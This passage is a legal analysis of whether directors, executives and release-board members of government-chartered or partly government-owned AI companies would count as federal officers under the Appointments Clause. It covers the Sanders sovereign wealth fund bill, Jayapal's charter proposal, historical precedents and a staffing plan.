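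Buying all the shares would give the government the votes to choose the whole board, which the original order did not. Even that may not be enough, because both appeals courts relied on the contrast in *Lebron* between Amtrak and a private corporation whose stock the government holds only temporarily. A company whose shares the Treasury had to sell within five years would closely fit the second description.

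If the government had no plan to sell the company, its control would look permanent. The company would still fail one part of the *Lebron* test, because Congress did not create it by special law. The Panama Railroad, which New York chartered and the United States later bought, suggests that a purchase can make up for this. The Office of Legal Counsel has also said that the exact wording of *Lebron* may not suit every case. But no court has directly decided the question for a company like this one, so the last row of the table is close to a guess. Congress could remove most of the doubt by giving the company a new federal charter that gave the President permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

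Directors of a company that had become part of the government would be officers only if they had significant authority. If they still approved the budget and chose the chief executive, they would probably have that authority, as the directors of a chartered company would. If the federal manager had taken over the board's powers, as the FHFA did at Fannie Mae, and the directors could only give advice, they would be federal employees, not officers.

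Directors elected by private shareholders might become federal officers on the day the Treasury bought the company's last share, without having been appointed in a way the Constitution allows.

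## Public seats on the board of a private AI company

The government can also influence an AI developer without chartering or seizing it. It can take shares and vote them, name some of the directors, or require the company to reserve board seats for certain kinds of people. Private managers still run the business, but they share the board with directors who serve a public purpose. Those directors are harder to classify than the directors of a chartered company, because they sit on a private board but may answer to the government.

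### Half the stock of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. BillTrack50 (2026) lists its referral to the Finance Committee that day as its last action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

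The bill would impose a tax that companies pay in stock. Any company whose AI and advanced robotics businesses take in more than $200 million a year would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held 50 percent of every class of its stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100. Whenever the company issued more stock, it would owe the government a matching amount to keep the government's share at half.

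The shares would go into a fund managed by a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI within the Treasury Department. The President would appoint the commissioners to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. The commission would vote all the shares.

The commission would also choose people to represent the fund on each company's board. Under the U.S. Senate bill, it must use its votes to put them on the board "in the largest number the Fund's equity interests entitle it to elect". Sanders (2026) had promised the government "equal representation" on each board in a June 1 Senate speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, but the bill neither sets a number of seats nor guarantees half of them.

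### The commissioners

The commissioners would almost certainly be officers of the United States. They would work in a federal department, in statutory posts that pass to their successors. They would vote half the stock of every large AI company, held in a single fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. The bill would also require them to use the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

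A commission that votes its shares to change how the country develops AI is doing much more than managing an investment. That is the reply to the main counterargument, which is the remark in *Springer* that voting government shares is "proprietary".

Senate confirmation is the right way to appoint officers of this rank, but the bill also requires the President to choose every commissioner from a list submitted by the Senate majority leader or the Speaker of the House. It sets no minimum length for the lists, so a leader who submitted a single name would in effect be choosing the commissioner, which Congress may not do. The bill also lets the President dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a restriction that will be hard to defend after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

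### What half the votes would do to the company

If an AI company became part of the government, all of its directors would hold federal posts, including those elected by private shareholders. A company covered by the Sanders bill would probably stay private under the *Lebron* test, because Congress did not create it and the public seats would make up only half the board, not a majority.

On a board of eight, four public directors voting together could block a model's release, but they could not order a release that the other four opposed. This veto gives them real power, but not the kind of control the Supreme Court described in *Lebron*.

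The bill could still give the government more than half the seats. In an ordinary corporate election, each share carries one vote for every open seat. If the fund cast 50 votes and the private shareholders, some of whom never vote, cast 40, the fund's candidates could win every seat. It is debatable whether the fund's shares would "entitle" it to those seats, since it would win them only because some private shareholders did not vote. A court that applied *Lebron* strictly could say that this is not authority to appoint anyone, while one that followed the 2015 Amtrak decision would give more weight to who actually picked the board.

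Under the bill's penalty clause, a company that underpaid the tax would owe enough extra stock to bring the government's holding to 60 percent or more. The fund could then elect most of the directors under ordinary voting rules, however the other shareholders voted. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell its stock, so its control would look more permanent than the conservatorship of Fannie Mae. The company would resemble the Panama Railroad, which the government bought rather than created, and a court might well treat the company as part of the government. In that case, a tax dispute could leave the company with federal directors who were not appointed in a way the Constitution allows.

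### The directors whom the commission would choose

If the company stays private, the status of the fund's representatives on its board is unclear. The bill requires them to advance the fund's goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". It overrides any contrary duty under the company's charter or state law, and it protects representatives from lawsuits for pursuing those goals. American Action Forum points out that this protection also covers other directors when they cooperate with the representatives.

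The Office of Legal Counsel asks whether a person's *position* is part of the federal government, which supports one argument for treating the representatives as officers. The board seat belongs to a private company, but the job of representing the fund would exist only because of a federal statute. A federal commission would choose the representatives, and the job's duties would pass from one holder to the next. The duty to put public safety ahead of profit would come from Congress, since ordinary shareholders don't give directors that duty.

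The argument against officer status is that the representatives would be voting on a private company's business. Each would have one vote, like every other director, and that vote would get its legal force from corporate law rather than the bill. The Justice Department regards the Reserve Bank members of the Federal Open Market Committee as officers, but that committee, unlike a private company's board, exercises federal power.

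The representatives' status could depend largely on how closely the commission supervised them. If it told them how to vote, they would resemble the deputy marshals in *Steele*, who use a superior's authority, and they could be federal employees rather than officers. The bill doesn't expressly let the commission instruct or dismiss them. It requires an annual report on the actions "directed by each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so the reporting clause may be left over from an earlier draft.

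The representatives are probably not officers under current law, but this prediction is weak. Justice Thomas would have more reason to call them officers, because the bill gives them a continuing statutory duty.

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality if it became law. The first lawsuit would probably be about the owners' loss of half their company rather than how the commission chose its directors.

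### Federal charters on the model of national banks

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, an idea modeled partly on the charters of national banks (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, October 1, 2026). Her National AI Charter Act is a legislative framework, not an introduced bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) noted in late November.

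A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide whether to approve smaller ones. Every company would need reapproval every ten years. Each board would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.

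A federal charter alone wouldn't make any of these people officers, since every corporation has a charter from some government, usually a state. A national bank gets its charter from the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, under a general law open to any qualified group of founders. Its directors swear an oath to obey the banking laws, but its shareholders elect them. The bank fails both halves of the *Lebron* test because the government neither creates it by special law nor picks its board. In 1987, the Supreme Court similarly held that a federal charter did not make the US Olympic Committee part of the government.

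Jayapal's charters would bring companies somewhat closer to the government than bank charters do. If Congress had to approve each large developer by name, its approval would slightly resemble creating a company by special law, although Congress would be licensing a business that already existed.

Who would choose the three special directors matters more. If shareholders elected the safety specialist and the public-interest advocate, and workers elected the union representative, federal law would only be setting qualifications. It already does that for listed companies, whose audit committees must consist of independent directors, and nobody thinks those directors are federal officers. If the Charter Authority chose all three, they would be more like the representatives in the Sanders bill. They would also be a majority on a board of five, so a company that wanted to stay clearly private would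 need a larger board.

The chief safety officer would be a private employee, even with the power to stop a launch, though the same job at a government-run company would probably be a federal office. Federal law can require a private company to create a post without making that post a federal office. Banks, for example, must appoint someone to run their anti-money-laundering programs.

Some people in Jayapal's plan would clearly exercise federal power, but they would work for the government. The head of the Charter Authority would decide which smaller companies could operate, and would be an officer for the same reasons as other licensing officials. Federal safety inspectors could order a company to trigger an emergency shutdown. They might be officers if they could decide for themselves when a shutdown was necessary, but probably not if they only carried out a superior's order.

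### Earlier boards with public directors

Congress has put public directors on the boards of private companies for more than two centuries, always as a minority in these three examples.

| Company | Directors chosen by the President | Senate consent |
|---|---|---|
| Second Bank of the United States, from 1816 | 5 of 25 | Yes |
| Comsat, from 1962 | 3 of 15 | Yes |
| Fannie Mae, shortly before the 2008 takeover | 5 of 18 | No |

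The government owned a fifth of the Second Bank of the United States' stock and kept its deposits there. In his political fight against the bank, President Andrew Jackson relied on the government directors to monitor it. In 1833 they reported to him on how much the bank was spending on printing, much of it to defend itself politically. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, and his allies kept them off the committees that made the important decisions. Jackson renominated several of them, and in 1834 the Senate rejected four of his nominees. The two sides were already disputing whether a public director works for the government or for the company.

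Comsat's public directors were a political compromise. Lee Loevinger, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, recalled in COMSAT History's *Lee Loevinger* that the satellite bill was close to an impasse in the Senate when he suggested letting the President appoint some but not all of the directors. He thought this did as much as anything to break the deadlock. Levin (1965) wrote in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* that Congress had rejected any form of government ownership or operation.

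The President chose all of Comsat's first directors. Under *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the part of the statute in which Congress set up the company, the President appointed the incorporators with the Senate's consent, and they served as directors until the shareholders could elect a board. After that, the President filled only three of the fifteen seats. Under the *Lebron* test, which the Supreme Court announced three decades later, those early appointments would not count as permanent control. Congress could therefore let the President pick an AI company's founding board without necessarily making the company part of the government, if private shareholders took over soon afterwards.

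The President appointed five of Fannie Mae's directors and could remove them for good cause. By statute, the five had to include people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, and someone with a record in consumer or low-income housing issues. President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, and the company continued to operate without them. Congress abolished the seats in 2008.

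None of this shows that these directors were officers, and no federal court seems to have held that they were. Senate confirmation at the Second Bank and Comsat is consistent with officer status but doesn't prove it, since Congress can require confirmation when the Constitution doesn't. At Fannie Mae, appointment by the President alone would have been valid whether the five directors were inferior officers or not officers at all.

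The history is more useful for judging the status of the companies. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that Freddie Mac, whose board then had the same five presidential seats out of eighteen, was not part of the government for constitutional purposes. Public directors made up between a fifth and a little over a quarter of each board in the table. A company under the Sanders bill would be well outside that range, so these precedents give only limited support for treating it as private.

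### Intel and US Steel

The government could take stakes in AI companies, as President Trump has suggested it might, without much involvement in their boards. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 10 percent of its stock. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on its board and would vote with the board on most matters put to shareholders. Owning stock on those terms doesn't make anyone at Intel a federal officer, and it gives the government no director whose status could be disputed.

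The federal government's power over US Steel lies mainly in a veto that an official exercises from outside the company. As a condition of approving Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in 2025, the government took a "golden share", a single share with special rights. It lets the President, or someone he designates, veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. The government can also name one independent director, who has one vote on a private board, much like each of Comsat's three.

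An AI company could also have a golden share, which might let the Secretary of Commerce veto any transfer of model weights to another country. Voters would know whom to blame for a bad decision, and the appointments question would hardly arise because the Secretary is already an officer. It would arise if the President gave the veto to a new "AI share representative" who held it indefinitely and used it independently. That person would probably be an officer, because the veto would come from the government's special rights and would bind the company even if every director disagreed.

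### Public agent or company fiduciary

A director named by the government could be an agent of the public who exercises federal power, or a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to serve another's interests) of a private company. Suppose the board of an AI company half owned by the government is voting on whether to sell a powerful hacking model to a foreign bank. The sale would be legal and very profitable, but the four public directors vote against it because they think the model might leak, and the sale fails on a tie.

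Someone who sees the four directors as public agents would say that the government has just stopped an export. The government put them on the board, they were following a goal that Congress had written into law, and no private owner had asked them to give up the money. If they aren't officers, the government can make export policy through people whom neither the President nor the Senate chose. Electing them at a shareholders' meeting doesn't change that, since the Appointments Clause exists partly to stop officials from acquiring power in ways the Constitution doesn't list.

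The argument for calling these directors fiduciaries goes back to the era of the Second Bank. In an 1824 case about Georgia's stake in a bank, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's dealings. On this view, the sale failed because a board deadlocked, which happens at ordinary companies too. The directors could not have stopped a rival developer from selling a similar model to the same bank. A cautious private director might also have voted no to protect the company's reputation.

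Federal ethics law also treats a director's loyalty to an outside company as separate from loyalty to the government. A criminal statute generally bars federal employees from working on government matters that affect the finances of an organization they serve as a director. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 208 to the Federal Communications Commission’s Representative* (1997) that the statute did not apply to an official on the board of a telecommunications fund, because the government owned, financed and controlled the fund. That reasoning would not cover a half-private AI company, so a Treasury official who joined its board might have to stay out of Treasury decisions about the company unless Congress made an exception.

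The fiduciary view is more convincing for directors like Comsat's, who join a private board as a small minority and have the usual duties to the company. It is much less convincing under the Sanders bill, which requires the directors to put public goals first and protects them from shareholder lawsuits. Congress could make them more like ordinary directors by dropping that override, but they would then find it harder to do the job Sanders wants them to do.

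## Who may appoint each post once its status is known

A post's status determines most of the hiring rules. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996), Congress may choose any method for selecting employees. Principal officers need Senate confirmation, but Congress can let a head of department appoint inferior officers. For an AI company, the most convenient head of department would be its own board.

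### When a board is a head of department

In the Supreme Court case *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the challengers argued that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not appoint the board's members because it was not a department like State or Treasury. Even if it was, they said, only its chairman was its head.

The Court rejected both arguments. It held that an agency is a department if it is freestanding, meaning that it is neither contained in nor subordinate to any other part of the executive branch. Congress had treated the Postmaster General as a department head in 1792, when it let him appoint deputies even though he was not in the cabinet. The SEC's powers generally belong to the commissioners jointly, and the commissioners do not report to the chairman. The Court saw no reason why a group could not head a department, since the Clause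 already provides for courts to make appointments collectively.

The board of a freestanding AI corporation could therefore probably appoint the chief executive, if Congress gave it that power and the directors supervised the chief executive's work. The Postal Service already works much this way. In 1991 a federal appeals court treated its Governors as a collective head of department and held that the Postmaster General was an inferior officer, because he served at the Governors' pleasure and lacked ultimate control. The Office of Legal Counsel agreed in 1996. It later warned that parts of that opinion might be out of date, but *Free Enterprise Fund* has since confirmed that a board can head a department.

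A corporation inside the Commerce or Energy Department would not itself be a department, so the Secretary would have to appoint its inferior officers, or at least approve them. In *Germaine*, the Supreme Court held that the Commissioner of Pensions was not a head of department because he ran a bureau within the Interior Department. The FBI is not a department either, despite its size, because it belongs to the Justice Department.

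It may be hard to tell whether a corporation is freestanding. Justice Samuel Alito, concurring in the Supreme Court's 2015 Amtrak decision, doubted that Amtrak was a department. The Secretary of Transportation sat on its board and could exempt it from certain statutory requirements, and an arbitrator chosen by another agency could overrule it on performance standards. Alito did not say how much outside control would keep a corporation from being a department.

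Congress might well give the Commerce Secretary a seat on the AI company's board and a veto over exports of model weights, which would raise the same doubt about whether the company is part of the Commerce Department. As a precaution, the charter could let the directors appoint the chief executive "with the approval of the Secretary of Commerce". If the company is part of the department, the Secretary's approval would probably make the appointment valid, and if it is freestanding, the directors would have made the choice. But the Secretary could then block any candidate.

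### A chief executive who votes on the board

Amtrak's president sat on its board, as chief executives of private companies often do. The U.S. President appointed the other eight directors with the Senate's consent, and those eight chose Amtrak's president. The government defended this arrangement by arguing that Amtrak's president was an inferior officer whom the other directors could dismiss at any time.

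Alito disagreed, reasoning that the people who head an agency must be principal officers and that any board member might cast the deciding vote. Someone who can determine a final decision is hard to describe as an inferior officer. He also thought the threat of dismissal meant little in a tie, because the directors on the winning side would have no reason to remove the person who had voted with them.

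The same thing could happen at an AI company with eight Senate-confirmed directors and a chief executive in the ninth seat. If the eight split evenly over releasing a model that is unusually good at hacking, the chief executive could cast the deciding vote for release. The four directors who favored release would be satisfied, and the four who opposed it would lack the votes to dismiss the chief executive, so nobody would effectively supervise the deciding vote.

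Alito wrote only for himself, and the Supreme Court left the question open. Some authority supports the opposite view. The Postal Service's Governors and the Postmaster General together appoint the Deputy Postmaster General, and the appeals court in the 1991 case found no constitutional problem with that. The Office of Legal Counsel suggested that adding an inferior officer to the group might be harmless for one specific appointment. That reasoning does not obviously extend to a chief executive who votes on everything, so Alito's objection is serious.

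The easiest solution is to let the chief executive attend board meetings without a vote. The President could instead nominate the chief executive for Senate confirmation, but that might leave the company without a leader for months.

### The arbitrator whom nobody supervised

Amtrak's case went back to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2016, the court ruled on the arbitrator who would settle any deadlock between Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration over performance standards. The Surface Transportation Board, a separate agency that regulates railroads, was to appoint this arbitrator. The court did not rule on how Amtrak chose its president.

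The court held that the arbitrator would be an officer, because the arbitrator's decision would be final and would affect the obligations of private railroads. The government argued that someone who resolved a single impasse was at most an inferior officer. If so, the appointment would have been valid, since the court accepted that the Surface Transportation Board was a department. The court conceded that the job was "banal", but answered that supervision, not the size of the job, separates inferior officers from principal ones. Nobody could review the arbitrator's decision, so the arbitrator was a principal officer and needed Senate confirmation.

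The court considered only the arbitrator's authority and not whether the position was continuing, which is one weakness in the ruling. An arbitrator who settles one dispute and leaves looks a lot like the merchant in *Auffmordt*, who was not an officer at all.

At an AI company, the ruling matters most for the release board. If neither the directors nor anyone else in the executive branch can overturn the board's veto, its eleven scientists are probably principal officers, and the Senate would have to confirm all of them. If the directors can overturn a veto and dismiss the scientists at will, the scientists are probably inferior officers whom the directors can appoint.

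The D.C. Circuit also held that Congress had violated the right to due process, because Amtrak had a duty to maximize its revenue and yet helped to regulate railroads that competed with it for scarce track. The court wrote that Congress's chartered companies "may either compete, as market participants, or regulate, as official bodies". A government-run developer that sold models while setting security rules for its competitors would face this objection even if the Senate had confirmed its whole board.

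In July 2018 the court repaired the railroad statute by removing the arbitration clause, according to Justia's *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (2018). After that, Amtrak could not impose a standard without the approval of a neutral federal agency.

### How Congress confers the power to appoint

Even a genuine head of department cannot appoint an inferior officer without a law that confers the power. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court (2025) was fairly relaxed about the wording of that law. No statute plainly stated that the Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the Preventive Services Task Force. The Court found the power by reading two laws together:

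- A 1999 law told the director of a health research agency to "convene" a panel of people with appropriate expertise. Since no other provision covered the choice of members, the Court read "convene" to include appointing them.
- A 1966 reorganization plan, which Congress ratified as law in 1984, transferred the functions of the Public Health Service and its officers to the Secretary. The Court held that this included functions Congress added later.

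The Court wrote that Congress "need not use magic words" and that, even if the statutes were ambiguous, it would choose a reasonable reading that kept the appointments valid. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that Congress must expressly exempt an inferior officer from the normal process of Senate confirmation.

A new AI company shouldn't rely on a similarly generous reading. If its charter let the chief executive "convene" the release board, no old reorganization plan would move that power to the directors. A plain sentence such as "The directors shall appoint the members of the release board" would satisfy both the majority and the dissenters. The charter would not have to list every post, because the Congressional Research Service reads a 1997 decision as allowing Congress to grant the appointment power without naming the exact position.

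The directors could not then delegate the power to appoint officers. In a footnote, the Supreme Court explained that a department head may delegate many functions, but not one that the Constitution requires the head to perform personally, such as appointing officers. A bylaw that let the chief executive pick the chief safety officer would be invalid if that post were an office. Letting a committee of three directors make the appointment would also be risky, because the head of the department is the whole board.

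### Search committees, nominating panels and recruiters

The company can keep most of its usual recruiting methods. The Congressional Research Service concludes that subordinates and outsiders may help find and vet candidates if the lawful appointing authority makes the final decision. One federal appeals court has held that interviewing potential nominees does not involve governmental authority. A recruiting firm could therefore draw up a list of thirty candidates for chief executive, and a search committee could cut it to three.

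The directors may not need more than one candidate to choose from. In *Hartwell*, the assistant treasurer in Boston selected clerks and the Treasury Secretary could only approve or reject them, but the Supreme Court still treated the Secretary as having appointed them. By analogy, the chief executive could propose a single candidate for finance chief, as long as the directors were free to reject that person. A rule requiring the directors to accept a search committee's choice would leave them with no decision to make.

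Nominating panels for directors need more care, because the President must choose those nominees personally. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the President to consider six names from a judicial body before appointing judges to at least three seats on a sentencing commission. Lists from congressional leaders carry much greater legal risk, as the Washington airports case showed.

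The law is unsettled on how large a role private groups may play in appointments. The Supreme Court has suggested that a law restricting the President's freedom to consult them would raise serious constitutional problems. The President could therefore ask a society of AI researchers for suggestions, but a charter that required him to pick from the society's list would be harder to defend.

Letting "the President alone" make appointments would avoid Senate confirmation but might not save him much work. It is unclear whether he can delegate such appointments for nonmilitary posts, so he might have to choose each of the eleven release board members himself.

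### Oath, commission, ethics and pay

Some consequences of being an officer come from the Constitution, while others depend on statutory definitions that don't match the constitutional ones.

| Rule | What triggers it | Can Congress exempt the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Oath to support the Constitution | Being an officer, though Congress can require employees to swear too | Not for officers |
| Commission from the President | Being an officer | No |
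| Rules for "officers" in Title 5, the federal personnel code | Mainly a law requiring a listed official to make the appointment | Yes |
| Rules for "employees" in Title 5 | Appointment by a listed official to supervised federal work | Yes |
| Criminal conflict-of-interest rule | Being a federal officer or employee | Yes |
| Pay limits | The company's charter and federal pay laws | Yes |

Article VI of the Constitution requires executive officers to swear an oath, and Article II requires the President to commission all officers of the United States. Justice Alito saw good reason to think that someone who has not sworn the oath cannot exercise significant federal authority. The railroads told the Supreme Court that Amtrak's directors took no such oath, and the government did not respond to that claim.

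In 2007, the Justice Department treated the oath and the commission as frequent results of holding an office, not as part of its definition. Swearing in a research engineer or skipping the chief executive's oath would not change whether either person is an officer.

Title 5 of the U.S. Code uses "officer" and "employee" differently from constitutional law. It defines an "officer" mainly as someone whom the law requires the President, a court, the head of an executive agency or the secretary of a military department to appoint, regardless of the person's power. A records clerk whom a statute requires an agency head to appoint could therefore be an officer under Title 5 and an employee under the Constitution.

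The word "employee" is even more confusing, because the U.S. Code's *Employee* section defines it to include officers. It also includes people appointed by other federal employees, so it could cover most of the AI company's staff. But Congress can exempt staff from these definitions. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §2104*, Postal Service staff are not "officers" under Title 5 unless another law makes them so. Such an exemption would not change anyone's status under the Appointments Clause.

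Few ethics rules depend on whether someone is an officer or an employee. One that does requires a new officer to swear that nobody paid for help in getting the appointment. According to the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*, "officer" in that provision means a civil officer appointed by the President, a court or a department head.

The main criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers both officers and employees. A researcher in either position who kept shares in a private AI developer would generally have to stay out of decisions that affected that developer's finances. For a company that recruits from its competitors, this restriction could be a bigger obstacle than the Appointments Clause.

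Officer status doesn't cap a salary either. When the Supreme Court decided *Free Enterprise Fund*, the chair of the accounting oversight board earned $673,000 and the other members $547,000, and all of them were officers. Congress could allow similar or higher pay at an AI company. It could also attach conditions, as it did at Amtrak. Amtrak's officers may be paid more than the general level at other railroads only for years in which Amtrak receives no federal assistance.

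Status also affects dismissal, because the power to appoint an officer normally includes the power to remove that officer unless a valid law provides otherwise.

### A staffing plan for the chartered company

This plan assumes a freestanding company with nine directors. The chief executive attends board meetings but has no vote. The directors can overturn any decision of the chief safety officer or the release board by a simple majority. They can also dismiss at will any officer they appoint. The charter names the posts that the directors must fill.

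| Post | Working status | Who finds candidates | Who signs the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Principal officer | White House staff, with outside suggestions | The President, after Senate confirmation |
| Chair | Principal officer, as a director | White House staff | The President, choosing among the confirmed directors |
| Chief executive | Inferior officer | A recruiting firm and a search committee | The full board |
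| Finance and procurement chief | Unclear, so treated as an inferior officer | The chief executive | The full board |
| Chief safety officer who can stop a deployment | Inferior officer | A search committee | The full board |
| Release board member with a binding vote | Inferior officer | A panel of scientists | The full board |
| Head of model training | Employee | The chief executive | The chief executive |
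| Security chief | Employee | The chief executive | The chief executive |
| Evaluator | Employee | The evaluation team | The head of evaluation |
| Research engineer | Employee | The research team | The hiring manager |

The directors would appoint the chief executive, the finance chief, the chief safety officer and the eleven scientists. For each appointment, the full board would vote on a named person and record the vote in a signed resolution that cites the charter. The appointee would take the oath and receive a commission before using any of the post's powers. If someone without authority had signed an earlier appointment, the board could ratify it and reappoint the appointee, as the Secretary of Health and Human Services did with the Task Force's members in June 2023.

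If Congress put the company inside the Commerce Department, the Secretary would have to make or approve those 14 appointments, and the charter would need to give the Secretary that power. If Congress instead kept the company freestanding but made the release board's veto final, the number of Senate-confirmed posts would rise from nine to twenty.

Under this plan, if vacancies left the board without a quorum, nobody could appoint a new chief executive until the Senate confirmed more directors. Congress could reduce that risk by letting directors serve until the Senate confirms their successors, or by providing for acting directors. Courts have upheld acting appointments to some other Senate-confirmed posts.
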